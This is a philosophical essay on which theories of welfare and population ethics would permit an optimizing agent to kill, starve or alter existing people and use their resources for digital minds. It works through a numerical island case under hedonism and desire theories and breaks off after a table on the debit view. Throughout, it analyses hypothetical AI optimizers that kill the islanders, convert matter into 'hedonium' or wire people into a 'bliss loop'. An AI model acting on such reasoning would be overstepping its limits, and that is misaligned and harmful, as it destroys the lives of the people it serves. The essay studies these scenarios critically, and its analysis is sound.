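# Which Theories of Welfare License an Optimizer to Replace Existing Beings

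## What replacement means, and a worked case

In moral philosophy, a being is replaceable if killing it can be permissible provided that another being with a life at least as good comes into existence. Philosophers first debated the idea for farm animals and later extended it to people. It is also relevant to any optimizer, an agent able and disposed to bring about whichever available outcome its instructions rank highest.

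Suppose that such an agent runs the farms, workshops and power supply of an island where a hundred people live. It is instructed to promote welfare, which is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. The agent calculates that the energy and materials that keep one islander alive could run ten digital minds on computer hardware, each enjoying its life as much as the islander does. It could kill the islanders, or stop feeding them, and use those resources to run the new minds. Whether it should depends on what "promote welfare" means, which the phrase leaves mostly open.

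### The parts of a value specification

A value specification contains everything that guides the optimizer's choices: a theory of welfare, a rule for comparing populations, and any limits on what the optimizer may do.

Theories of welfare fall into three main families. According to hedonism, welfare is only pleasure minus pain. Under desire theory, also called preference theory, welfare is getting what one wants. Under an objective-list theory, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020), a draft paper on the moral claims of future machine minds, adds a view related to the objective list, that welfare is flourishing, the exercise of a being's characteristic capacities.

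A population view ranks outcomes in which different beings, or different numbers of beings, exist. Such a view answers whether adding happy creatures can make the world better, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives as typical of the field. Impersonal views rank outcomes by the welfare they contain, regardless of who has it. The best known is the total view, which ranks one outcome above another if its total welfare is greater. On a person-affecting view, welfare matters only, or mainly, as a gain or loss to beings who exist whatever the agent chooses.

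Constraints are rules against kinds of act, such as killing, that hold even when the act would have the better outcome.

An optimizer needs a theory of welfare, a population view and a position on constraints. If the agent on the island has hedonism but no population view, it can measure the pleasure in each life but can't tell whether a thousand new lives make up for the loss of a hundred old ones. If it has the total view without a theory of welfare, it can't tell how much each life adds to the total. A mind that wants very little and always gets it, for instance, does well on desire theory but may have almost none of the goods on an objective list. Leaving out constraints is also a choice, because an optimizer with no rule against killing will treat killing as one more means to the outcome it ranks highest.

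### Four things called replacement

Replacement here means killing or starving existing beings, or letting a population die out, so that their resources can support new beings.

The simplest form of replacement is to kill one being and create another. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) calls a being replaceable if one may painlessly kill it, provided one also causes another to exist whose life would contain at least as much intrinsic good as the rest of the life one ends.

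An agent can reach much the same result without violence by withdrawing resources. Shulman and Bostrom describe how this could come about through ordinary institutions. If people can build digital minds until the minds' wages only just cover their running costs, wages could fall below what a human needs to stay alive. The usual remedy is a universal basic income, but equal payments to a fast-growing digital population would shrink towards the subsistence level of a machine. Payments that went wherever they did the most good would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the research group Arb Research, replies that fairness does not demand equal payments. Many states pay disabled citizens a benefit that others do not get, and few people call this discrimination,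 so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This is a good answer to the argument from equal treatment, but it does not restrain an optimizer that sends each unit of resources wherever it yields the most welfare.

Altering the islanders is harder to classify than removing them. The agent might rebuild them, step by step, into minds that need few resources to run and are easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to the human psyche risk destroying personal identity, or other features of human nature that people value. If an islander survives the process, she has gained an odd sort of benefit, but if she does not, the agent has replaced her with something that started out in her body. Deciding whether she survives requires a theory of personal identity, which a value specification may well not contain.

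Finally, a population can die out. The islanders live out their lives, have no children, and leave the island to their successors. In a passage that Knutsson (2017) translates, the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö welcomes the prospect of humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier beings. He may have had this sort of peaceful, gradual change in mind.

These differences matter because a rule against one course can leave the others open. A ban on killing, for example, does not by itself require anyone to keep supplying food.

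### From the pig to the human race

The argument began as a defence of eating meat. *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* (Delon, 2016) traces a version of it to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that people are better off for eating animals and that the animals "are never the worse for being dead". In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen used the idea against vegetarians. He wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand nobody would breed pigs.

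Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, answered Stephen the same year. In *The Philosopher and the Pig*, Salt (1896) has the pig protest that it did not "purchase life on condition of my own butchery". The speech rested on two arguments, which Salt (1923) set out more fully in *A Metaphysic of the Larder*. One was that Stephen's reasoning would excuse almost anything. A member of parliament had told the House of Commons in 1883 that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all, and vivisectors made the same case for breeding guinea pigs. In a 1914 version that Delon quotes, Salt added that the argument must also apply to mankind. The other argument was that a being that exists can be happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing". Salt concluded that nobody can weigh a life against never having lived, so the breeder has done the pig no favour to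 set against its death.

The philosopher Peter Singer agreed with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975) but, as Delon recounts, changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979). He was persuaded by two cases from Derek Parfit, which he retells in *Taking Life*, a chapter from the book's third edition (Singer 2011). In the first, a woman three months pregnant learns that her child will have a defect that makes life considerably worse, though still worth living, and that a harmless pill would cure it. In the second, a woman who is not yet pregnant learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, but that a child she conceives later will not. The first woman doesn't bother to take the pill, and the second doesn't bother to wait. The first woman's child can complain that her mother should have taken the pill, but the second woman's child has no such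 complaint, since waiting would have produced a different child. Parfit and Singer nevertheless judge the two women equally in the wrong. If that is right, the better life of a child who never existed matters morally, and Salt's ban on comparisons with the non-existent is too strict.

Both cases compare one child with another, and a child is born either way, so they do not show that an additional happy life improves the world. They also involve no killing. Singer concludes only that condemning the woman who would not wait means giving up the "prior existence" view, on which only beings who will exist anyway count, for the total view or something closer to it.

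On the total view, he argues, Stephen was right in principle. This is what Singer calls the replaceability argument: if someone kills an animal, another can make up for it, so long as the new animal's life is as pleasant as the dead one's would have been. The view treats sentient beings rather like receptacles for something valuable, and a broken receptacle does not matter if the contents go into another without spilling. Singer cautions against taking the metaphor too literally, because pleasure cannot exist apart from a being who feels it. He also draws out two consequences that a meat-eater should find unwelcome. If some animals are replaceable, so are humans at a similar mental level. And if it is good to create happy life, it is presumably good to have as many happy beings as the planet can hold, in which case people should make way for a much larger number of small happy animals. Put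 digital minds where Singer has mice and this is already the choice on the island. (Singer denied that beings who want to go on living are replaceable, and his defence of them rests on a particular account of desire.)

*Utilitarianism and the morality of killing* (Jamieson, 1984) presents what Jamieson called the Replacement Argument. It is meant to prove that utilitarians have no grounds to object if someone painlessly kills all of humanity and replaces them with equally happy people who would never otherwise have lived. Jamieson reported that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this argument. According to Knutsson, who collects similar cases from other writers, the argument has barely appeared in the academic literature since.

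The argument changes when it moves from pigs to people. Delon points out that a good life might offset an early death in either of two senses. The animal itself may be better off with a short happy life than with none, or it may lose by dying young while the benefit to the world as a whole outweighs its loss. A farmer can appeal to both senses, since the pig would not have existed without the plan to eat it. The islanders existed before the optimizer's plan, so only the second, impersonal sense can justify replacing them.

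Jamieson's version also makes the newcomers only as happy as the people they replace, so a utilitarian would have no objection to the killing but no reason to carry it out either. If the newcomers are better off, or if more of them can live on the same resources, replacement makes the outcome better. Delon reads the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare as having already drawn the stronger conclusion about animals, that replacing them is required wherever it does the most good. An optimizer by definition pursues the highest-ranked outcome, so it would replace existing beings whenever that outcome involves replacing them.

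### The worked case

The island supplies 1,000 resource units a year for 50 years. Each of the 100 islanders uses 10 of these units a year, so they use the whole supply. Each has lived 30 years and has 50 left. Every year of an islander's life contains 1 unit of welfare, where 0 is a year neither good nor bad for the person living it. A new mind needs 1 resource unit a year, so the same supply could support 1,000 new minds for the 50 years.

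In both versions of the case, a new mind needs fewer resources than a person. Its welfare is 1 a year in the first version, the same as a person's, and 2 a year in the second.

| Outcome | Lifetime welfare of each islander | Lifetime welfare of each new mind | Total welfare from now on | Total including the past 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the islanders | 80 | no new minds | 5,000 | 8,000 |
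| Replace them, cheap version | 30 | 50 | 50,000 | 53,000 |
| Replace them, better version | 30 | 100 | 100,000 | 103,000 |

Keeping the islanders produces 100 × 50 × 1 = 5,000 units of welfare over the period. The new minds produce 1,000 × 50 × 1 = 50,000 units in the version where they fare as well as the islanders, and 100,000 in the version where they fare twice as well. The islanders' past adds 3,000 units to every row, so it doesn't change the ranking by totals, but it does affect how good each islander's life is as a whole. In both versions, each islander loses 50 units by being replaced, for a total of 5,000. Keeping one islander alive means not creating ten new minds, whose lives would have contained 500 units in total, or 1,000 in the better version.

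The versions differ in a way the last column doesn't show. An islander who lives out her life has a lifetime total of 80. A new mind in the cheap version has only 50, so the whole gain comes from there being more minds. In the better version each new mind has 100, so each new life is also better than an islander's. This difference matters a great deal on some population views and not at all on others.

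The case is deliberately simplified. It assumes that death is painless, creating new minds uses no resources, nobody elsewhere grieves or becomes afraid, and the welfare of people and machines can be measured on one scale. Apart from any suffering from hunger, the figures are the same whether the agent kills the islanders or cuts off their supply. If the islanders die out at their own pace, they use the full 50 years' supply themselves, and replacement makes a difference only if the island keeps producing afterwards. Later sections reuse these figures.

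### Why new minds might be cheap

A tenfold advantage may look like an assumption chosen to force the result. The suspicion has a long history, because philosophers have often invented beings with extraordinary capacities to embarrass utilitarians. The most famous is Robert Nozick's utility monster, from 1974, which gains far more utility from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarianism therefore seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Parfit replied that a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life is hard to imagine, but that a very large population is easy to imagine and gives the same result.

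Shulman and Bostrom avoid the word "monster" as potentially offensive and use "super-beneficiary" for a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into welfare. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more because it has a higher moral status. The worked case gives everyone the same status. They list nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Some depend on a particular theory of welfare. For example, more intense pleasures matter if hedonism is true, and easily satisfied desires matter if a desire theory is true. Others would work on almost any theory that allows digital minds to have welfare at all.

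Copying is one of these. With enough hardware, software can be copied exactly and almost instantly, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces an infant. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Copying also speeds up turnover, because when someone deletes a digital mind, a mature copy of the newest version can immediately run on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favor such replacement. The new minds could therefore be replaced too, and their 50-year lifespan in the worked case is only an assumption.

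The resources needed to sustain a life matter more. A digital mind needs no housing or transport and isn't affected by disease or bad weather. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, far more than the island's ratio of ten to one.

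Digital minds could also run fast. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. They argue that the benefit of a longer life should be measured in subjective time, the time a mind experiences. Extra speed requires extra hardware. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, estimates that doubling the speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human. If so, speed adds little welfare per unit of hardware and mainly affects who gets it. Suppose the proportion held exactly on the island. One mind running a thousand times faster than the others would use all 1,000 units a year and live through 50,000 subjective years. Its welfare in the cheap version would be 50,000, the same total as a thousand ordinary minds,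 making it a utility monster without any unusual pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom note that this route is especially relevant to person-affecting views, since an existing mind can be the one that speeds up.

The best size of mind to create depends on whether welfare rises faster than cost as minds get larger. Minds might range from something like an insect's, or even a thermostat's, to a single intelligence with more computing power than all of humanity, and both cost and welfare presumably rise along the way. Suppose a mind that costs *c* units a year has welfare of *c* raised to some power *a*. A budget of *B* units supports *B*/*c* such minds, and their combined welfare is *B* × *c*^(*a* − 1). If *a* is less than 1, welfare grows more slowly than cost, and the best use of the budget is a great many tiny minds. If *a* is greater than 1, welfare grows faster than cost, and a few giant minds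 are better. With the island's 1,000 units and *a* at one half, a thousand one-unit minds have a combined welfare of 1,000 a year, while one mind that takes the whole budget has about 32. With *a* at 2, the single large mind has a million.

Neither result favours anything the size of a human. That would require a threshold or kink in the curve near the human scale. Shulman and Bostrom find such a coincidence somewhat suspicious, although they allow that it might arise more naturally on theories that tie welfare to human experience or human nature. Even if human size were ideal, a different design might be better, since much of the cortex processes detailed visual information and blind people appear to be just as aware as anyone else.

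*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes two good criticisms. The first is that copying shows that digital minds could come to outnumber humans, and so might one day have most of the welfare, but not that they get more welfare from each unit of resources, which is what "super-beneficiary" means. In the worked case, if a new mind needed 10 units a year, as a person does, only 100 could live on the island, and total welfare would be 5,000 with either population, however quickly the new minds multiplied. Their advantage in the low-resource version comes entirely from needing fewer units each. The second criticism is that Shulman and Bostrom call lower costs plausible but give little argument for them beyond the falling price of hardware. That seems fair. Nobody knows what it costs to run a digital mind with a human level of welfare, because nobody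 knows what such a mind requires. The case for low-cost minds rests on there being several independent routes to them, any one of which would be enough, and on the lack of any special reason why evolution should have found the most efficient design.

### How many digital minds there may be

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, forecasters, AI researchers and specialists in digital minds. The survey defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the chance that someone will ever create one at 73 per cent. The median estimate of the chance that they will arrive was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

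Respondents then assumed, for the sake of argument, that a machine-learning system becomes the first digital mind no later than 2040, and estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of different numbers of humans. The median answers were two years for a million humans, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority thought it would take far longer, which raised the mean for a billion to 89 years, even excluding people who answered "never". Most doubted that anything like a utility monster would matter much so soon. Asked what share of digital welfare would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity ten years after the first digital mind, respondents most often said zero, and the median was 7.5 per cent. A significant minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23 per cent. The majority's forecast looks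 more like the version of the worked case in which the gain comes from the number of minds than like Nozick's utility monster.

Minds that can have welfare can also suffer. Survey respondents leaned slightly towards expecting digital lives to be good on balance, but a fifth of those who answered expected the opposite. If the island's new minds had welfare of −1 a year, replacing the islanders would leave the world 55,000 units worse off than keeping them. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably includes too many people who regard digital minds as likely or important, so the probabilities may well be too high.

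*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts digital minds by outward traits, which are easier to observe. A system qualifies if it shows enough of these traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, whether or not it feels anything. On that definition, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects most of them to be virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters, and thinks consumer demand will limit their number more than computing power will. Consumer demand would not limit an optimizer that made minds for the sake of their welfare, so we can infer little from these figures about how many it could run.

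They also don't establish whether the systems have welfare, and the worked case assumes that the new minds do. If they don't, the islanders lose 5,000 units and no one gains anything, so no specification that aims at welfare could recommend replacement. Uncertainty about whether the new minds have welfare gives the islanders only limited protection. An optimizer that uses the total view and weighs each outcome by its probability would multiply the new minds' potential welfare by the chance that they have any, then compare the result with the islanders' certain 5,000 units. In the version where the new minds would have 50,000 units, it chooses replacement once that chance exceeds one in ten. In the version where they would have 100,000, the threshold is one in twenty.

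## Hedonism and the production of pleasure

An optimizer built on hedonism, which counts only pleasure minus pain as welfare, needs a way to add pleasures up. *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (Rosenqvist 2020), a doctoral thesis that partly defends the duty to produce as much pleasure minus pain as possible, gives a formula for any stretch of experience:

pleasure minus pain = sum of (duration × pleasantness) − sum of (duration × unpleasantness)

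Each sum covers all the sensations in the stretch. The formula measures pleasantness because two similar readings leave too much out. If only sensations of pleasure and pain counted, the theory would exclude calm, which feels good, and anxiety, which feels bad. Counting only attitudes, such as being pleased that one can sleep late tomorrow, would exclude any creature that has feelings but no thoughts about them, such as the garden snail in Rosenqvist's example. The choice affects the island because minds that need less in order to count take fewer resources to run.

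The formula doesn't refer to the being who has the pleasure. Fifty years at 1 unit a year total 50 units whether one islander lives them all or fifty people live one year each. The order of the pleasures doesn't matter either, nor does whether anyone remembers them.

Knutsson doubts that pleasure comes in units that anyone could add up like this. He compares asking how much pleasure a joule of energy could produce to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what a unit of fear or pride is. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. But a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might score highly on this measure without enjoying itself very much. This doubt doesn't particularly protect the islanders, because whoever writes the specification must still choose a unit, and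 that choice could decide which beings the optimizer prefers.

### Death as lost pleasure

Murder is wrong on this theory because it causes pain and prevents future pleasure. If the death is painless and nobody expects it, the only loss is the future pleasure, 50 units for each islander. The formula has no separate term for the death itself, the projects it interrupts or the islander's wish to stay alive. Her wish counts only through the pleasant or unpleasant experiences it brings her.

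Singer imagines animals with no sense of their own future that die while unconscious and are replaced by the same number of new animals. He argues that, as far as the animals' awareness goes, this is no different from the first group falling asleep and waking up, so the births make up for the deaths. He exempts self-aware beings because they have preferences about the future. A hedonist can't exempt them for that reason, because under hedonism self-awareness affects total welfare only by making a life more or less pleasant.

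This is why his image of beings as receptacles suits hedonism. Singer illustrates the consequences with an organ bank. Parents have each newborn cloned, and the clones are altered so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. They live happily until surgeons kill them humanely for their organs, and sales of the organs pay for the next generation of clones. The clones exist only because people want organs, so Leslie Stephen's argument that the demand for bacon benefits pigs would also imply that the demand for organs benefits the clones. A hedonist who counts the pleasure of future clones can object only if the arrangement produces less pleasure than some alternative.

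The islanders each lose 50 units only if their lives are pleasant on balance. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström 2014), a blog post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Häggström asks whether evolution might have deluded people about their own happiness. If every sentient being in fact suffered more than it enjoyed, the best possible total would be zero, and an AI that maximized pleasure minus suffering would try to bring about a world without sentient life. This follows from ordinary hedonism, without the extra weight that negative utilitarians give to suffering. It is hard to believe that every possible being suffers more than it enjoys, since a designed mind might feel no pain at all, but it is easier to believe this of beings that evolved. If the islanders' true welfare were −1 a year, a painless death would spare each of them 50 units of misery, and an optimizer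 would have a reason to kill them even if it could create nobody else.

### Happier minds by design

Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways in which designed minds could get more pleasure than people do. One, which they call hedonic skew, is to change how much time a mind spends in the good and bad states that humans already know. Human pleasures are limited in many ways. Hunger regulates how much people enjoy food, and libido regulates how much they enjoy sex. The pleasure of high status is scarce because not everyone can have it. Boredom and tolerance reduce the enjoyment of almost any continuing experience. These mechanisms evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and a designer could leave them out, along with most pain.

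Skew alone could produce the better version of the worked case. Suppose an islander's welfare of 1 a year consists of 2 units of pleasure minus 1 of pain. A new mind with the same pleasures and no pain would have a welfare of 2 a year.

The other route, hedonic range, is more speculative. It would give new minds pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if the intensity of a feeling corresponds to how strongly it drives behaviour, it should have evolved to match what was at stake for reproduction. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring. No meal or sexual encounter offers a comparable gain so quickly, since starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few children on average. Selection would therefore have favoured agonizing pains more than equally intense pleasures. Engineered minds need not be shaped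 by the same pressures, so their best experiences might be as rewarding as the worst torments are awful.

The argument explains why people would lack such pleasures even if they were possible, but doesn't show that they are possible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* points to views on which they are impossible. If pleasure is the satisfaction of bothersome needs, there may be nothing better than complete contentment, and some Epicureans likewise held that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On such views hedonic range adds nothing, but a designer could still use hedonic skew by keeping a mind at that limit all the time.

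A hedonist also has no special interest in intensity. As Knutsson notes, the aim is the largest sum of pleasure, and many mild pleasures might add up to more than a few overwhelming ones. Ecstatic minds would be the best use of the island's resources only if they produced more total pleasure from those resources than minds with milder pleasures would.

### Hedonium

An optimizer that maximizes pleasure need not limit itself to minds that resemble people. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) called computing hardware optimized to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium". He argued that if a civilization devoted even a modest share of a galaxy's resources to it, all human and animal life would be negligible in the hedonist's total. His default guess was that pleasure and pain would take equal energy to produce. One commenter objected that horrific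 pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that this difference reflects how evolution wired animals and need not apply to artificial minds.

In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced on the quotation page *Hedonium*, Bostrom describes how an AI might make hedonium. The AI would leave out any mental faculty not essential to pleasure, perhaps including memory, perception and language, and run little more than the circuits for reward. It might simulate those circuits only coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery. A forum post, *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, gives the example of a computer that simulates someone at the moment a marriage proposal is accepted and runs that moment in a loop. This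 would probably use far less computing power than simulating the whole relationship each time.

Suppose that on the island, nine-tenths of a new mind's resources go to faculties that pleasure doesn't require. The optimizer could drop those faculties and run 10,000 streams of pleasure instead of 1,000 minds, which would raise the total in the cheap version from 50,000 to 500,000. The new minds are therefore no safer from replacement than the islanders were. If the streams share machinery, it may also become unclear how many beings there are, but a hedonist who adds up pleasure doesn't need to know.

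How much of a mind an optimizer can leave out depends on its definition of pleasure. A bare reward circuit might have pleasure if pleasure is a pleasant sensation. But if pleasure is an attitude towards something one believes or imagines, the optimizer has to build a more complex mind, because a circuit with no thoughts can't have such an attitude.

In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI that is instructed to do what is morally right and discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". The AI in this scenario follows its instructions correctly and has no hostility to people.

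### Stimulating the people who already exist

The same theory can also lead an optimizer to keep people alive and alter their brains. On the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a summary of Bostrom's book describes an AI whose goal is to "make us happy". The AI puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop". Creating new minds that feel pleasure would not meet this goal, because "us" refers to existing people and they would be no happier.

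The idea goes back to an experiment in the 1950s, in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals press a lever to switch on the current. When the electrode was in certain regions, a rat would neglect its food and keep pressing, sometimes every few seconds for hours. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart discussed the results in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973) and imagined a man who does his full share of work in an office or factory, then spends a few hours each evening at the switch, with no bad after-effects. He concluded that a pure hedonist would have to call this the golden age we have been striving for.

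Most people would be appalled to learn that they were to start using the electrodes tomorrow, even if they knew that they would be perfectly content once they had started. Smart thinks this explains some of our reluctance to call the electrode user happy, because calling someone happy partly expresses approval of their way of life. A strict hedonist can count the dismay against the change only for as long as it lasts, which will be brief if the optimizer acts quickly.

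Whether stimulation is better than replacement depends on the resources it requires. Keeping an islander alive uses as many resources as ten new minds. To produce more pleasure than they would, she needs a welfare above 10 a year if each new mind has a welfare of 1, or above 20 if each has a welfare of 2. If the treatment used 2 units of resources a year, these thresholds would rise to 12 and 24, and the island could support only 83 of its 100 people. Shulman and Bostrom expect that changing living humans this much could require brain surgery or extensive drug treatment, which might be expensive or impossible at first. If someone did find a way to produce such bliss in a human brain, designers could probably build something similar into new minds.

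Stimulation looks better if creating new minds takes a lot of resources, but the worked case assumes it doesn't. If creating them used more than nine-tenths of the island's 50-year supply, replacement in the cheap version would produce less pleasure than leaving the islanders alone, and stimulating them would produce the most.

### Higher pleasures, security and fear

To avoid these results without giving up the theory, a hedonist might adopt John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are better in kind than others, so that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Smart saw the appeal of this view. If a contented sheep were as good as a contented philosopher, he wrote, we ought ideally to use contraception to shrink the human population and raise many more sheep. The same reasoning would then favor fish over sheep and beetles over fish.

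Smart compares Mill's theory to a product, *x* × *y* × *z*, in which *x* is pleasantness and the other factors are further qualities of the experience. An experience with no pleasure in it is worth nothing, but two equally pleasant experiences can differ in value. If the islanders' pleasure is higher in Mill's sense and the new minds' is not, the theory multiplies the islanders' pleasure by some number. A multiplier above 10 would save them in the cheap version, and one above 20 would save them in the better version. If no amount of lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one, producing simple hedonium could never justify replacing them.

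But new minds might also enjoy poetry and mathematics, perhaps more deeply than any islander. The multiplier would then apply to their pleasures too, and would no longer protect the islanders from replacement. Smart asked whether someone who ranks Socrates above the fool should also give precedence to a conscious, ultra-intelligent machine. Mill's distinction makes replacement harder, because the successors must be sophisticated, but it may also favour those successors.

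A hedonist can also defend higher pleasures as a means to other pleasures. Poetry keeps its appeal longer than a child's game and may make its readers more useful to others. Smart found this defence adequate for ordinary life but doubted it would work "in a world made safe for electrode operators". He also thought replacing people with contented animals could never become a live issue because nobody would have any chance of getting the idea adopted, but an optimizer powerful enough to run the island would not need to persuade anyone.

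People are also protected in a different way, because they enjoy feeling safe and a policy of replacement would frighten them. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) notes Singer's view that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, must appeal to effects on others to explain why killing persons is especially wrong. Those effects can be absent. In a passage of *Practical Ethics* reproduced in the blog post *Freethought #Fridayreads* (2014), Singer argues that this reason does not apply to killing newborn infants, because nobody old enough to understand the policy could feel threatened by it. He agrees with Bentham that infanticide need not cause "the slightest inquietude to the most timid imagination".

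On the island, fear would have to be enormous to change the result. Replacement produces 45,000 more units than keeping the islanders in the cheap version, so each of them would have to suffer 450 units of fear beforehand, nine times the welfare she has left to lose. In the better version the figure is 950. The optimizer could also prevent this fear by replacing everyone at once and without warning. The pleasure of security wouldn't protect the islanders either, because it comes from believing that one is safe. They would enjoy a false promise of protection as much as a true one, and the optimizer could design new minds that felt secure all their lives.

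### Whose pleasure counts

None of this settles whether the new minds' pleasure should count. Singer observes that hedonistic utilitarians may accept or reject the replaceability argument, depending on whose good they think matters. Smart compared a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings. He preferred the larger population but admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. He and that person could still agree about what pleasure is and how much of it each being has.

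If we count only the people who will exist whatever the optimizer does, replacing the islanders loses 5,000 units and gains nothing, while stimulating them to a welfare of 10 a year would raise their total from 5,000 to 50,000. If the new minds' pleasure counts equally and the optimizer adds it all up, replacement yields a net gain of 45,000 units in the cheap version and 95,000 in the better version. Under hedonism, the only reason to spare islanders whose lives are pleasant is the pleasure that replacing them would destroy, but hedonism licenses replacement only when combined with a population view that counts new pleasure.

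## Desire theories and the wish to go on living

Desire theories seem to give a stronger reason not to kill the islanders than hedonism does. Most people want to go on living, and if welfare consists in getting what one wants, killing them makes them worse off whether or not they feel the loss. An islander who dies in her sleep doesn't suffer, but her death frustrates her desires to finish her boat, see her daughter grow up and still be alive next year.

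### Singer's case for persons

Singer relied on this idea through three editions of *Practical Ethics*. His theory at the time was preference utilitarianism, which holds that the right act best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. Killing a person who prefers to live is therefore wrong unless other preferences outweigh hers. To support exempting self-aware beings from replacement, Singer imagines being self-aware and then being merely conscious. Only a self-aware being can want to finish a degree, have children or wake up tomorrow, so the birth of another being does not make up for its death.

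In the first edition, Singer tentatively applied the total view to beings without self-awareness and a prior-existence view to persons, according to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*. From the second edition on, he hoped that preference utilitarianism would separate the two groups without a second population view. His case then depended on whether a theory of welfare alone can make someone irreplaceable.

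The line between the groups is blurred. In the National Humanities Center's *Comments on* (2011), an online discussion of Singer's chapter, Singer answers the philosopher Lori Gruen's objection that a cow walking towards greener grass has a desire she must stay alive to satisfy. He agrees that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and that the wrongness of killing varies with it. The islanders are well above any plausible line. Whether the new minds are above it too depends on their design, and a mind with no wish for a future would be as replaceable as Singer's sleeping animals.

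### Hart's challenge

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reviewed the first edition and doubted that moving from pleasure to preferences had changed anything. Under preference utilitarianism, an agent must still maximize a total. If the preferences of others can outweigh even the desire to live, Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?"

To apply this to the island, let a unit of welfare be a unit of satisfied desire, weighted by the desire's strength. Each islander's wish to live, together with the plans that depend on it, is worth 50 units. The totals are then the same as under hedonism, so the wish to live counts but is outweighed by at least ten to one.

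Desires that already exist can also outweigh a person's wish to live. R. G. Frey imagined millions of people coming to want one person dead, and asked why her desire to live should prevail over all of theirs. Singer replied that at the most fundamental level every desire counts, even a torturer's, although society should discourage such desires and give them no weight in everyday decisions. Zuolo (2016) argues in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* that Singer cannot rule out in theory that a self-conscious being might have stronger preferences that could be satisfied only by killing another. So Singer never gave persons absolute protection. To answer Hart, he needed to show that an agent can't outweigh existing desires by creating new ones.

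### The debit view

Singer answers that satisfying a desire someone already has is good, but creating a desire in order to satisfy it is not. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. People do go for a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but they do it for pleasure, which they wanted anyway. Singer therefore proposes that an unsatisfied desire is like a debit in a moral ledger, and that satisfying it only cancels the debit.

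This debit view explains a puzzling pair of common judgments. Most people think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable, but don't think anyone has a duty to have a child who will be happy. The miserable child's desires leave debits that nobody can cancel. A happy child's desires create debits too, but satisfying those desires only brings the balance back to zero.

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, compares the debit view, which he calls anti-frustrationism, with three other ways to turn satisfied desires into a level of welfare. Let *D* be the strength of a desire and *S* the degree to which it is satisfied, from 0 to 1. Leaving aversions aside, a person's welfare at a given time is:

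- totalism: the sum of *D* × *S*
- proportionalism: the sum of *D* × *S*, divided by the sum of *D*
- differentialism: the sum of *D* × *S*, minus the sum of *D* × (1 − *S*)
- anti-frustrationism: minus the sum of *D* × (1 − *S*)

Suppose that each being on the island has desires of strength 1 in every year of its life, all of them satisfied, and that killing an islander leaves her wish for another 50 years frustrated, at a strength of 50. If the optimizer adds up welfare across beings, the cheap version comes out like this:

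| Rule | Keep the islanders | Replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Proportionalism | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Differentialism | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Anti-frustrationism (the debit view) | 0 | −5,000 |

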